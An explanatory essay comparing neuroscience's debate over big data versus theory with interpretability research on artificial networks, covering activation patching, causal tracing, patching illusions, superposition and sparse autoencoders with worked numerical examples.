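Churchland and Sejnowski argued in 2016 that missing network data held theory back, and they also expected scale to change people's ideas. Some psychologists had dismissed reinforcement learning as too weak to explain much of cognition. Then AlphaGo, which combined it with large artificial networks, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The basic idea was decades old, but its critics hadn't seen what it could do with enough computing power.

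New techniques can also produce new concepts. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* gives the example of the receptive field, which came out of single-cell recording. Another example is the neuron. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used a stain that showed whole cells to argue that the nervous system consists of separate neurons. But Camillo Golgi, who had invented the stain, thought nerve fibres formed a continuous net, so the images alone didn't settle the question.

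In 2025, The Transmitter published an ambitious call for data, *Accepting “the bitter lesson” and embracing the brain’s complexity*. Neural activity depends on the species, the task, the animal's history and much else, so a result from one tightly controlled experiment may not hold in another. The essay therefore urges neuroscientists to pool their recordings and train very large models on them, which would take shared archives, professional engineers and more computing power than any single laboratory can afford.

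In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, described a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then stalls, and a more general method eventually overtakes the program by using far more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that programmers should build in only general methods of search and learning that let a machine find those contents for itself.

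This lesson is about making machines perform well. The defeated chess researchers complained that people don't play by brute search. That didn't matter to the result of the match, but it matters in neuroscience, which has to explain how people play. The lesson applies more directly to brain-computer interfaces, where the main goal is accurate prediction. It also leaves room for simple theories of how brains learn, though what they learn may be hopelessly complicated. Sutton's own learning rule is a general method of the kind he recommends, and it fits on one line and became one of neuroscience's best theories.

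### Is there a protein archive for the brain?

Supporters of large models often point to AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But protein researchers had several things that neuroscientists lack.

| | Protein structure | Brains |
|---|---|---|
| What the model starts from | A sequence of amino acids | An image, a task, earlier activity or a wiring diagram, depending on the question |
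| What it has to predict | The positions of the atoms | Spikes, calcium signals, blood oxygen or behaviour |
| Correct answers to learn from | Measured structures | Recordings of small parts of brains, but no known algorithms |
| Shared archive | The Protein Data Bank | Several archives, none as broad |

The Transmitter's *AI can’t solve the brain without data that fit together* (2026) argues that the last row matters most. Crystallographers spent decades standardising how they reported their methods before AlphaFold appeared. Neuroscientists often don't report details that change their results. For example, a small voltage arises where the fluid in a glass electrode meets the fluid around the cell. Some laboratories correct for it and others don't, which can shift the recorded voltage by 10 to 15 millivolts. The squid axon's threshold was about 8 millivolts above rest, so an error of that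 size could badly mislead anyone modelling when a cell fires.

The essay also describes work by Shreejoy Tripathy and colleagues, who used thousands of published reports to estimate the effects of such differences. Accounting for these effects raised their accuracy in assigning new recordings to known types of neuron from 48% to 81%. Much of the apparent variety among cells came from differences between laboratories. The essay's author declares a conflict of interest, having founded a company that develops data-management software, but Tripathy's result doesn't depend on the author's interest.

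Collecting more incompatible recordings would therefore do little good. Better standards would help, but Sejnowski and colleagues warned in 2014 that neuroscientists can standardise data only within a technique. To combine spikes from monkeys making decisions with brain scans of people making them, someone has to decide what the two have in common, which takes a concept. Protein researchers, by contrast, had already agreed that they wanted to predict a protein's shape.

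### The case for starting with behaviour

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer et al., 2017) argues that researchers should usually work out what an animal is doing, and by what steps, before they look for the circuits responsible. Switching neurons on or off can show that they cause a behaviour, but not what rules the behaviour follows. Krakauer and colleagues complain that papers often hide this gap with a vague verb, as in "the circuit is involved in the behaviour".

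One of their examples is the barn owl, which can locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the owl's right reaches its right ear first. If we ignore the way sound bends around the head, the difference in arrival time is:

time difference = d sin θ / c

Here d is the distance between the ears, θ is the angle of the sound from straight ahead and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. If the ears are 5 centimetres apart, a sound from 43 degrees to the right reaches the right ear about 100 microseconds before the left.

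In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could turn this difference into a direction. Signals from the two ears travel along fibres that delay them by different amounts, and each neuron in a row fires only if both signals reach it together. The table shows five such neurons, with all times in microseconds. Arrival times count from the moment the sound reaches the right ear.

| Neuron | Delay from right ear | Right signal arrives | Delay from left ear | Left signal arrives |
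|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 150 | 150 | 50 | 150 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

Only neuron 4 receives both signals at once, so its firing indicates to the rest of the brain that the sound is 43 degrees to the right. A sound from straight ahead would make neuron 3 fire instead.

Decades later, experimenters largely confirmed this scheme in barn owls. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have understood the owl's circuit from anatomy and recordings alone. That seems right, because although a stained slice shows fibres of different lengths, a researcher who didn't know what problem the circuit solves would have little reason to think the extra length was useful.

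Gerbils solve the same problem as owls with a different algorithm and a different circuit. Krakauer and colleagues take this as further evidence that researchers need explicit hypotheses about algorithms. But the gerbil supports their case less well than the owl does, because both animals can turn towards a sound, and researchers had to study their brains to show that they do it differently.

The same order of work helped with Parkinson's disease. Losing dopamine makes people move slowly, but that doesn't explain why their movements are slow rather than, say, inaccurate. Tests of how patients trade effort against accuracy suggested that they had lost some of their implicit motivation to move fast. Other researchers then designed a similar experiment for mice and found cells in the striatum whose activity followed the vigour of a movement. Silencing those cells made the movements less vigorous.

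Scientific American's *Is Neuroscience Limited by Tools or Ideas?* agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that neuroscientists should study natural behaviour, but disputes their argument that behaviour is like the flocking of birds, which nobody could work out by dissecting one bird. It points out that simulations produce flocks from simple rules for individual birds, such as steering in the average direction of their neighbours. The article is right that the parts can in principle explain the whole. But people had to watch flocks before they could guess the rules, and Krakauer's advice to study behaviour first depends only on that.

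The reply also blames a neglect of evolution. Many researchers study vision in mice because good genetic tools exist for them, even though vision isn't one of their main adaptations. Some of the largest recordings and the best wiring diagram of mammalian cortex come from this work, so if the criticism is right, they describe a poorly chosen system.

### Frégnac's complaint and the 2018 debate

Yves Frégnac objected mainly to how the field had organised itself. His 2017 essay in Science, *Big data and the industrialization of neuroscience*, questioned the large projects that hoped to simulate a human brain. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, quotes his worry that "wishful thinking has replaced the conceptual drive behind experiments". In a later version, *"Big Data" and Industrialisation of Neurosciences*, Frégnac (2018) called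 on researchers to identify the bottlenecks before industrialising anything, and to pursue several theory-driven plans in parallel. Ben-Ari (2017), in *Technology is a useful servant but a dangerous master*, agreed and added that very large projects use up the money for other approaches.

The Human Brain Project supports much of this, since it set up large-scale data production before its members had agreed on a question. The International Brain Laboratory's map is a good counterexample, because its grid of probes detected choice signals that few people had thought to look for. Frégnac's advice to try several plans at once would allow for surveys like this, as long as they didn't take most of the budget.

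The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Watch the Debate* (2018) summarises a debate between four speakers on big data and big theory, which the society held in Boston that March. Alona Fyshe, a computer scientist, thought that researchers with enough data needn't commit to a strict theory, and wanted to "let the data kill our little darlings". Eve Marder warned that people who model large numbers of neurons must either leave out biological detail or end up with something they can't understand. She had argued in *Understanding Brains* (2015) that intuition about how to treat data may matter more as the data grow.

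Gary Marcus criticized the search for one circuit that the brain uses for everything, arguing that biology is diverse at every level. He also cited Gregor Mendel, who inferred that heredity works through discrete factors before anyone knew what they were made of. Mendel needed both counts from thousands of pea plants and an idea of what to count, so his example does not fully support either side.

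Jack Gallant called the debate "silly" and said the real question was which shortage limits progress more now. That is a better question, because the answer can change over time and can differ between memory and vision. Florian Engert, who studies zebrafish at Harvard, takes a similar view in ScienceNordic's *Big data*. He calls big data "absolutely necessary and absolutely insufficient" and wants neuroscientists to choose the data they need instead of collecting more and more.

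### Theorists and experimenters who seldom work together

Anne Churchland and Larry Abbott (2016), in *Conceptual and technical advances define a key moment for theoretical neuroscience*, argued for theory without asking for less data. They said that better tools increase the need for theory, because people need models to interpret what the tools record. According to Yeager (2016), in *Theoretical Brain Studies Highlighted in Special Issue of Nature*, they expected a general understanding of the brain to come from loosely combining many different approaches. This aim is modest and realistic, but researchers still have to connect those approaches.

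The Transmitter's *Breaking the barrier between theorists and experimentalists* suggests that few people are trained to combine theory and experiment. Its author, who worked on the experiment that teleported mice to test theories of dopamine, complains of "random walk science", in which experimenters with no hypothesis choose their next study by looking at their last one, so the field moves in all directions at once. Someone who takes 100 steps in random directions typically ends up only about 10 steps from the start, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps.

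In 2023 the author taught a course for graduate students who did experiments, and asked each to bring a current project. Many of them thought "computation" meant the software they used to analyse their data. They spent most of the course formulating a clear theoretical question, and the author doubts that it changed how they worked afterwards. One course is weak evidence, but the work on dopamine shows what closer contact between theory and experiment can achieve. The US BRAIN Initiative also called for more of this contact in its plan for 2020 to 2025, which *Computational neuroscience* quotes.

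### What if there is no compact theory?

All these proposals assume that there is something simple to find. In *Lost in translation*, Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019) doubt it, partly because doctors need predictions for individual patients, which a theory of the average brain may not provide. For example, ambulance crews could improve the average outcome of strokes by giving clot-dissolving drugs without waiting for a scan. But about 10% of patients have a bleed instead of a clot, and the drug could kill or further disable them.

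Nachev and colleagues give two reasons to think that an adequate model must be very complicated. First, many parts of a brain may jointly produce each effect. When researchers switch off units in a trained artificial network, its performance often declines gradually, and they can't find one critical unit. Second, brains may differ from each other in important ways. The human genome can hold about 6 billion bits of information, but a brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, and recording even one bit for each would take about 17,000 times as much. The rest must come from chance and learning, so different people may end up with different solutions. Averaging them would then be like averaging photographs of 45 different watch mechanisms, which produces a blur that resembles none of them. Nachev and colleagues conclude that computers should generate hypotheses from large datasets, and that researchers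 should judge a model by how well it predicts individuals it hasn't seen.

The first reason holds only for some systems. The worm's response to a touch on its tail, for example, fails without one particular class of neuron. The argument from the genome is better, but it applies only to a list of connections. If such a short genome can produce a working brain, the rules for growing and learning can't be very long. A theory of those rules could be compact even if no two brains are wired alike. The lobster's stomach shows that this is possible on a small scale, because hundreds of thousands of different model circuits produced a rhythm that takes one sentence to describe.

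A related argument is that scientists may have to choose between accuracy and understanding. Chirimuuta compares programs that infer intended movements from activity in the motor cortex. A method from 1986 combines the neurons' preferred directions, the directions of movement for which they fire fastest, and gives more weight to neurons that are firing faster. If one neuron's preferred direction is right, another's is up, and both fire 30 spikes a second above their usual rate, the program infers a movement at 45 degrees, halfway between the two. The method falsely assumes that preferred directions are evenly spread, but it was easy to understand, and people used it for almost three decades. Newer programs are more accurate but harder to understand.

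For some purposes, prediction matters more than explanation. Gessell, in *(Behind The Stage of) Prediction and Topological Models in Neuroscience*, would choose a model that predicts who will get dementia over one that explains why. But for a scientist who wants an explanation, a large predictive model can become one more thing to explain. "You can't explain one black box with another black box," Ellie Pavlick said in The Brown Daily Herald's *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience* (2026).

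The neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes a more practical problem in The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (2026). Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they trained it further to infer the force of gravity, it produced different laws for different subsets of the data. Zador notes that Newton's law barely improved predictions of where planets would be, but unlike the network, it also covered falling apples and tides. However, Vafa's group knew that a simple law existed because they had used it to generate the orbits. The experiment shows that a model can predict well without learning the compact theory behind its data, but it can't show that such a theory of the brain exists.

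### Where did the successful theories come from?

One way to judge these positions is to look at whether the idea or the data came first in the best cases.

| What the theory explained | Where the idea came from | When the main data came |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve impulse | Physical chemistry, and trial calculations from 1947 | Mostly afterwards, in 1949 |
| Dopamine bursts | Computer science in the 1980s | Puzzling recordings before anyone applied the equation, and direct tests afterwards |
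| Contrast responses in the fly's eye | Information theory, applied to the senses by 1961 | Afterwards, in 1981 |
| Striped receptive fields in V1 | Information theory and the statistics of images | Before the explanation of 1996 |
| Sound location in owls | A psychologist's proposal in 1948 | Decades afterwards |

The order varies, but most of the ideas came at least partly from outside neuroscience. Roland complains that neuroscientists borrow many of their concepts, and that concepts made for other systems can't explain how neurons work together. These cases suggest that borrowing is fine when the borrowed idea is an equation that can turn out to be wrong. Borrowing a metaphor, such as the brain as a computer, is much less useful. None of the five needed an especially large dataset.

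We can't tell from these five successes whether it works better to start from concepts or from data, because nobody has a list of the theories that led nowhere. Suppose researchers start 100 projects from a theory and 5 succeed, while they start 20 from a large survey and 2 succeed. A list of successes would have five theory-led projects and two surveys, although the surveys succeeded twice as often. Large recordings are also recent, so researchers have had little time to get ideas from them. And Churchland and Sejnowski's complaint was about networks, while most of the successes concern single cells, or cells that send similar signals, where a few good measurements can be enough.

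### Evidence that could settle it

A fairer test would keep the ideas the same and add data, or keep the data the same and add an idea. The simulated zebrafish comes close to the first test, since adding the wiring diagram was enough to improve the same search for models. By contrast, making image classifiers larger and training them on more pictures eventually did little to improve their predictions of neurons' activity, which suggests that modellers need something else.

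The bitter lesson would have strong support if a model trained on pooled recordings could predict what happens when a new laboratory silences part of a brain during an unfamiliar task. A strong case for putting concepts first would need a hypothesis from behavioural work that explained choice signals the International Brain Laboratory has already recorded, and then correctly predicted the effects of silencing them.

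The idea that brains have no compact theory is harder to test, because failing to find one doesn't prove that it isn't there. But researchers could simplify an accurate model step by step and check how accurate its predictions for new individuals remain. If every simplification reduces accuracy, the complexity is probably real. If the model stays accurate with only a few variables, those variables are a good place to look for a theory.

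In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained artificial networks with only one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals and people in tasks where they learned from rewards. These networks often predicted choices better than the standard equations did, and about as well as much larger networks. They were also small enough to interpret. If a network sums up an animal's preference for left over right in one number, researchers can plot how that number changes after each possible outcome and see the learning rule as a few curves.

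The same year, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues used a language model to write short programs that predict the choices of people, rats and fruit flies. Their system kept the programs that predicted best and prompted the language model to improve on them. Many of the resulting programs beat models experts had written by hand, and people could read the code.

Zador wrote in April 2026 that turning a large dataset into something short enough to teach remained a human activity for now. These studies suggest that machines had already begun to do it, at least for simple choices. They used the method Sutton recommends, search with plenty of computation, and produced the kind of short description Krakauer wants. But people had designed the tasks and chosen what data the machines received, mainly a record of choices and rewards. If a rat had been following a smell left by the previous rat, neither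 method could have detected it.

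## What does interpretability share with neuroscience, and where does it have the advantage?

Interpretability researchers use methods much like those of neuroscience, and sometimes take them directly from it. But they can record every input an artificial network receives and every number it computes, which removes most of the shortage of measurements that limits neuroscientists. Some of the methods still give misleading results, and a few of these failures would be very hard to notice in a brain.

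### Studying an image classifier like a piece of visual cortex

*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reviewed statistical methods that suit both neuroscience and interpretability. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed studying the image classifier InceptionV1 one unit at a time, and even one weight at a time, as a biologist might study cells.

One of Olah and colleagues' main examples is a family of curve detectors, units that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. They used classic tests from visual neuroscience. They collected the photographs that activated each unit most, showed it artificial curves, and rotated images, finding that its response faded as the next unit's grew. They also read the weights, which no physiologist can do with a cell in V1. Each detector is excited by simpler detectors for similar angles, arranged along the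 path of the curve, and inhibited by those for opposing angles. They then set weights by hand to follow this description, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence for the description, because a wrong one would probably have produced units that behaved differently.

Most of the main methods in interpretability have a counterpart in neuroscience.

| In a brain | In an artificial network | What the artificial case adds |
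|---|---|---|
| Tuning curve | Plot a unit's activation against one property of the input | Every unit, without noise |
| Images designed with a predictive model of a neuron | Feature visualisation: start from noise and adjust the image until it strongly activates a unit | Researchers use the unit itself, not a model of it |
| Lesion or silencing | Ablation: set a unit's activation to zero | Exact and reversible |
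| Stimulation | Activation patching: replace an activation with its value from another run | Can copy a natural pattern exactly |
| Connectome | Circuit read from the weights | Sign and strength of every connection |

Seeing every unit doesn't settle what the meaningful parts of a network are, because some units, unlike the curve detectors, respond to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If two connected units each have five unrelated meanings, the weight between them could link any of 25 pairs of meanings. Olah and colleagues also found a car-detecting unit whose signal the next layer spread across several units that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has units. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these mixed features.

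### Activation patching, step by step

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which parts of the model supply the city, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the activations of one component, such as a layer.
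2. Run it on the Colosseum sentence, but replace that component's activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the model continue as usual, and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris.

Suppose the model's score for Paris minus its score for Rome is 6 in the first run and −6 in an unpatched run on the second sentence. If patching one layer raises the difference from −6 to 3, the patch has closed 9 of the 12 points between the two runs, or 75%. If patching another layer leaves the difference at −6, that layer doesn't determine the city by itself. Repeating this for every component maps where the information matters.

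Ablation can show that a component is necessary, and patching can show which information it carries. Neuroscientists can make chosen cells fire with a laser, but they can't patch a whole brain area, which would require making it repeat its exact activity from an earlier trial while the rest of the brain responds to something new.

Patching helped another group work out how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". As Makelov and colleagues describe the result, the model finds the two names, detects which one is repeated and predicts the other. It does this with attention heads, which move information between words. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name to ignore, and heads in layers 9 to 11 copy the remaining name. This explanation answers all three of Marr's questions for one small task. Nobody can yet answer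 all three for the task that the International Brain Laboratory's mice perform with a wheel.

### What complete access provides

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of working on artificial networks and urges researchers to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible". The table compares these advantages, and the known training objective, with the shortages in neuroscience.

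| Shortage in neuroscience | What an artificial network offers | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy recordings of some neurons, for limited stimuli | Every activation, for millions of inputs | Deciding which patterns matter |
| Connectomes without signs or strengths | Every weight | Working out what many weights do together |
| Imprecise interventions | Exact changes to any activation or weight | Choosing among a vast number of possible changes |
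| No two brains alike, and no brain lasts | Unlimited identical copies | Knowing whether a finding applies to another network |
| Unknown goals | A known training objective and known data | Finding the procedures that training produced |

Image classifiers have another advantage because they apply the same filter across the whole image, which leaves fewer distinct units to study. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* estimates that the early layers of InceptionV1 contain only about 1,000 distinct units, compared with about 150 million neurons in human V1. A small team can look at all 1,000. Looking at every weight in a large language model is impractical, since a person who spent one second on each of 100 billion weights would need more than 3,000 years.

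Researchers can repeat an experiment on an identical copy of a network. Everyone who studies InceptionV1 can examine the same car detector, whereas physiologists lose access to a neuron when the animal dies or the probe moves. But a finding about one network may not hold for the next. Olah and colleagues suggested that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had seen curve detectors in several, but described their evidence as anecdotal. If the suggestion is wrong, interpretability researchers will have the same problem as modellers of the lobster's stomach, where very different circuits produce the same rhythm.

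Knowing the training objective is of limited help. Researchers can know that a language model learns to predict the next piece of text without knowing that it picks "Mary" by looking for a repeated name. The engineers who train a network also know its architecture and learning rule, so they start with everything that Richards and colleagues count as its theory. That definition therefore leaves out most of what interpretability researchers want to find out.

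When researchers have complete access to a network and still misunderstand it, the cause must be their methods, the concepts they use to describe it, or its complexity, rather than missing measurements. Researchers also had full access to the microprocessor, and that access wasn't enough to explain how it worked.

### Where a fact is, and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing, a form of patching, to test whether knowing where a model stores a fact tells researchers where to edit it. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the location of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the words "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. If it rose to 0.462, about half the original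 value, that would suggest that those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They then used an existing method to edit the weights of one layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer. Contrary to expectation, edits didn't work best in the layers that tracing picked out. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

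Part of the reason is that the edits nearly always worked. The average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tested other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

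Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up its answer over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override the others. The tracing map could still be correct, because information may travel through one place during a run but be easiest to change in another. The study covered only two models and short factual sentences, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. But in many earlier papers, researchers had confirmed that they'd found the right component by editing it and seeing the behaviour change, which is weak evidence if an edit works almost anywhere.

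### A link that the experiment creates

Patching only part of a component can also mislead researchers. Because features often correspond to directions across many units, researchers sometimes patch along only one direction. Makelov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units and outputs the same number it receives.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
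| Weight from the unit to the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Input of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input of 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input of 1, patched from the run with 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 copies the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. The patch in the last row acts along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. It sets their sum to 3, the value from the other run, and leaves their difference at 1, so unit 1 becomes 2 and unit 2 becomes 1. The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if the input had been 3. The patch gets this result by switching on unit 2, which the network never uses, but an experimenter who saw only the outputs would conclude that the patched direction carries the input through the network.

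Makelov and colleagues then looked for this illusion in GPT-2 Small's handling of names. They searched automatically for the direction that best reversed the model's choice, first among the units of a single layer that contributes little to the task, and then in the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads and adds to. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction would remove the preference, and a larger one would reverse it.

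| What they patched | In the single layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The best direction | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction, without the part that should have no effect | 14% | 128% |

In the single layer, one direction seemed to account for almost half the effect, although replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the part of that direction that can't affect the output should have made no difference, but it eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream passed the same check, so patching along a direction isn't always misleading.

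The distinction between real and illusory directions isn't always absolute. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in the toy network, someone could rotate the axes and describe the illusory direction as the one that carries the signal. In GPT-2, that would mean mixing activations from different components, which makes the description less convincing. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of edit Hase's group used. An edit could therefore work by activating an unused pathway, even if the layer never stored the fact.

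### Summaries that fail on new data

Interpretability researchers also use dimensionality reduction to summarise a network's activity. To test such summaries, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained networks on sequences of balanced brackets and on computer code, then replaced the networks' internal activity with simplified versions. The simplified networks imitated the originals well on data like the training data, but less well on data with a systematically different structure. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new data that the original handled correctly, and sometimes it did better than the original, so anyone relying on it would overestimate the original's ability.

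*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives one reason for such failures. Principal components analysis keeps the directions with the most variance, but a network may use little variance for something important. Suppose an easy feature moves the activity by 3 units in either direction and a hard one moves it by 0.5 at right angles to the first. Their variances are 9 and 0.25, so the first component captures 97% of the total and contains nothing about the hard feature. In one real network, keeping two components preserved perfect accuracy on an easy feature, but accuracy on a hard one stayed at chance with fewer than four.

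They discovered this by running the network on a simplified version of its own activity. Nobody can restrict a mouse's brain activity to two principal components to see which abilities the mouse loses.

### How many interventions would it take?

Better methods might fix these illusions, but some limits may come from the networks themselves. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes a result showing that fully understanding a network's circuits can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In the worst case, even an approximate understanding is infeasible.

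Silencing units one at a time can mislead, because units can work in combination. If either of two units can produce a behaviour, silencing each alone will suggest that neither matters. Testing 1,000 units singly takes 1,000 runs, but testing every pair takes 499,500 and every group of three about 166 million. With n units, each either working or silenced, there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten units and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Makelov and colleagues cite work that found such backups in language models, where later components, normally inactive, took over when researchers removed an earlier one.

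The worst case is like a combination lock that gives no hint until every digit is right. Many networks are probably easier, since a worst-case result has to cover every possible network, including ones that training would never produce. If a behaviour depended on one unit out of 1,024, and silencing the others did no harm, researchers could find it in ten runs by silencing half of the remaining candidates each time. They can also use the weights to see which units could affect each other.

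The curve detectors and the name circuit show that people can find some circuits without trying every combination. But people may have found these because they were easy to find, so we can't infer much from them about how hard the rest will be. The same arithmetic of combinations applies to brains, where each intervention also takes far longer.

### Should interpretability researchers learn from neuroscience?

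Some researchers think neuroscience can supply the concepts that interpretability lacks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) draws on philosophers who study explanation in biology and neuroscience, and argues that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. A biologist can explain a circuit by the firing of its neurons, and that firing by ion channels, but neither level is the true one. The right division depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. The paper also repeats Krakauer's advice to study behaviour carefully, especially unusual cases and breakdowns, because these can show which algorithm a system uses. The name task fits this advice well because researchers could say exactly what the model had to do before they looked inside it.

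In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, Ba (2025) describes an obstacle to understanding both brains and language models: single neurons respond to several things at once. Ba's group used a type of sparse autoencoder to separate the responses of dopamine neurons into one part that reflects an event's value and another that reflects its salience. Ba asks whether components like these are the real ones, and recommends studying both brains and machines with puzzles and games, which are structured enough to narrow down the possible algorithms.

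*Trading places* is much less hopeful. It warns that the tools neuroscientists commonly use don't easily explain complex systems, and that neuroscientists keep using them largely because they have nothing better. Lindsay likewise found little empirical evidence that the tools quickly identify what researchers are looking for. On this view, interpretability researchers who copy neuroscience are adopting methods that have not explained much there.

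Some neuroscientists also don't want to help. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) is an attendee's account of a talk Olah gave at a large neuroscience conference that year. Olah urged the audience to work on language models, arguing that if people can't understand those, they probably can't understand brains. An openly hostile question drew applause. The account agrees that language models are easier to study, but says Olah misjudged an audience that wanted to understand animals.

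The warning in *Trading places* about these tools is right when researchers rely on them alone, but the work on curve detectors suggests that even an old tool can be useful if its results can be checked. Olah's group thanked the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for challenging them in 2019 over not using tuning curves, and thought his criticism had made their work much stronger. They used the tuning curves to form a hypothesis about what the units detect, then tested it by examining the weights and building copies by hand. A physiologist who finds an equally clear peak in a recording from V1 can't check it by rebuilding the cell.

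## Will scaling interpretability tools produce understanding?

Researchers found the curve detectors and the name circuit largely by hand, but doing this for every circuit in a large model would take far too long. Many hope to speed up the work by training sparse autoencoders to split a model's activity into millions of features, using language models to label the features, and having AI agents run the experiments. They hope the results will eventually add up to an account of the whole model.

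*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve practical goals such as controlling it. Scaled-up tools have already helped with practical goals, especially safety audits of new models, but they haven't come close to letting anyone predict what a large model will do on arbitrary inputs.

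### Why one unit responds to several things

Sparse autoencoders come from the theory of superposition, which holds that networks represent more features than they have units. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic worked out when this benefits the network.

Suppose a network has two units and needs to represent three features. It can give each feature its own pattern of activity:

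| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each unit's activity by that feature's pattern, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the totals for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer reads A correctly and ignores the others. If A and B are both present, it reads each at half strength. But if each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, A and B occur together in only one input in 10,000 on average. The network has gained a third feature, but it occasionally makes mistakes. An experimenter who recorded only unit 1 would find that all three features affect it, and might waste time looking for what they have in common.

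Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of problem. When features were common, the networks represented about as many as they had units and dropped the rest. They represented more when features were rare, often arranging them in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. This work provides a theory in the strict sense, at least for toy networks, because a few assumptions explain why units respond to unrelated things and predict when they will.

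The theory also suggests using sparse coding to recover a model's features, which should work if the model's activity is a sum of a few active features from a large set. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) wanted to solve superposition first and address scale afterwards. But real models don't always fit the theory's assumptions. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two directions, while a standard sparse autoencoder gives each feature only one.

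### How to train a sparse autoencoder, and what it misses

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations, x, at one place in a model and computes:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

reconstruction = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Training adjusts W, D, b and c over a huge number of activations to minimise reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, the same kind of objective Olshausen and Field used. But an autoencoder calculates z in one step instead of searching for the best z, which is much faster, though less accurate. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest entries of z.

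Researchers scale this up by adding columns to D, training on more activations and repeating the process for other layers. In 2023 Anthropic split a layer of 512 units into several thousand features. In May 2024 it trained a dictionary of 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and a month later OpenAI announced one with 16 million features for GPT-4. One of Anthropic's features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When researchers held that feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Groups have since released dictionaries for many open models, but *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that training a full set for a large model is still very expensive.

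Even the largest dictionaries were incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them. The dictionaries also left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained.

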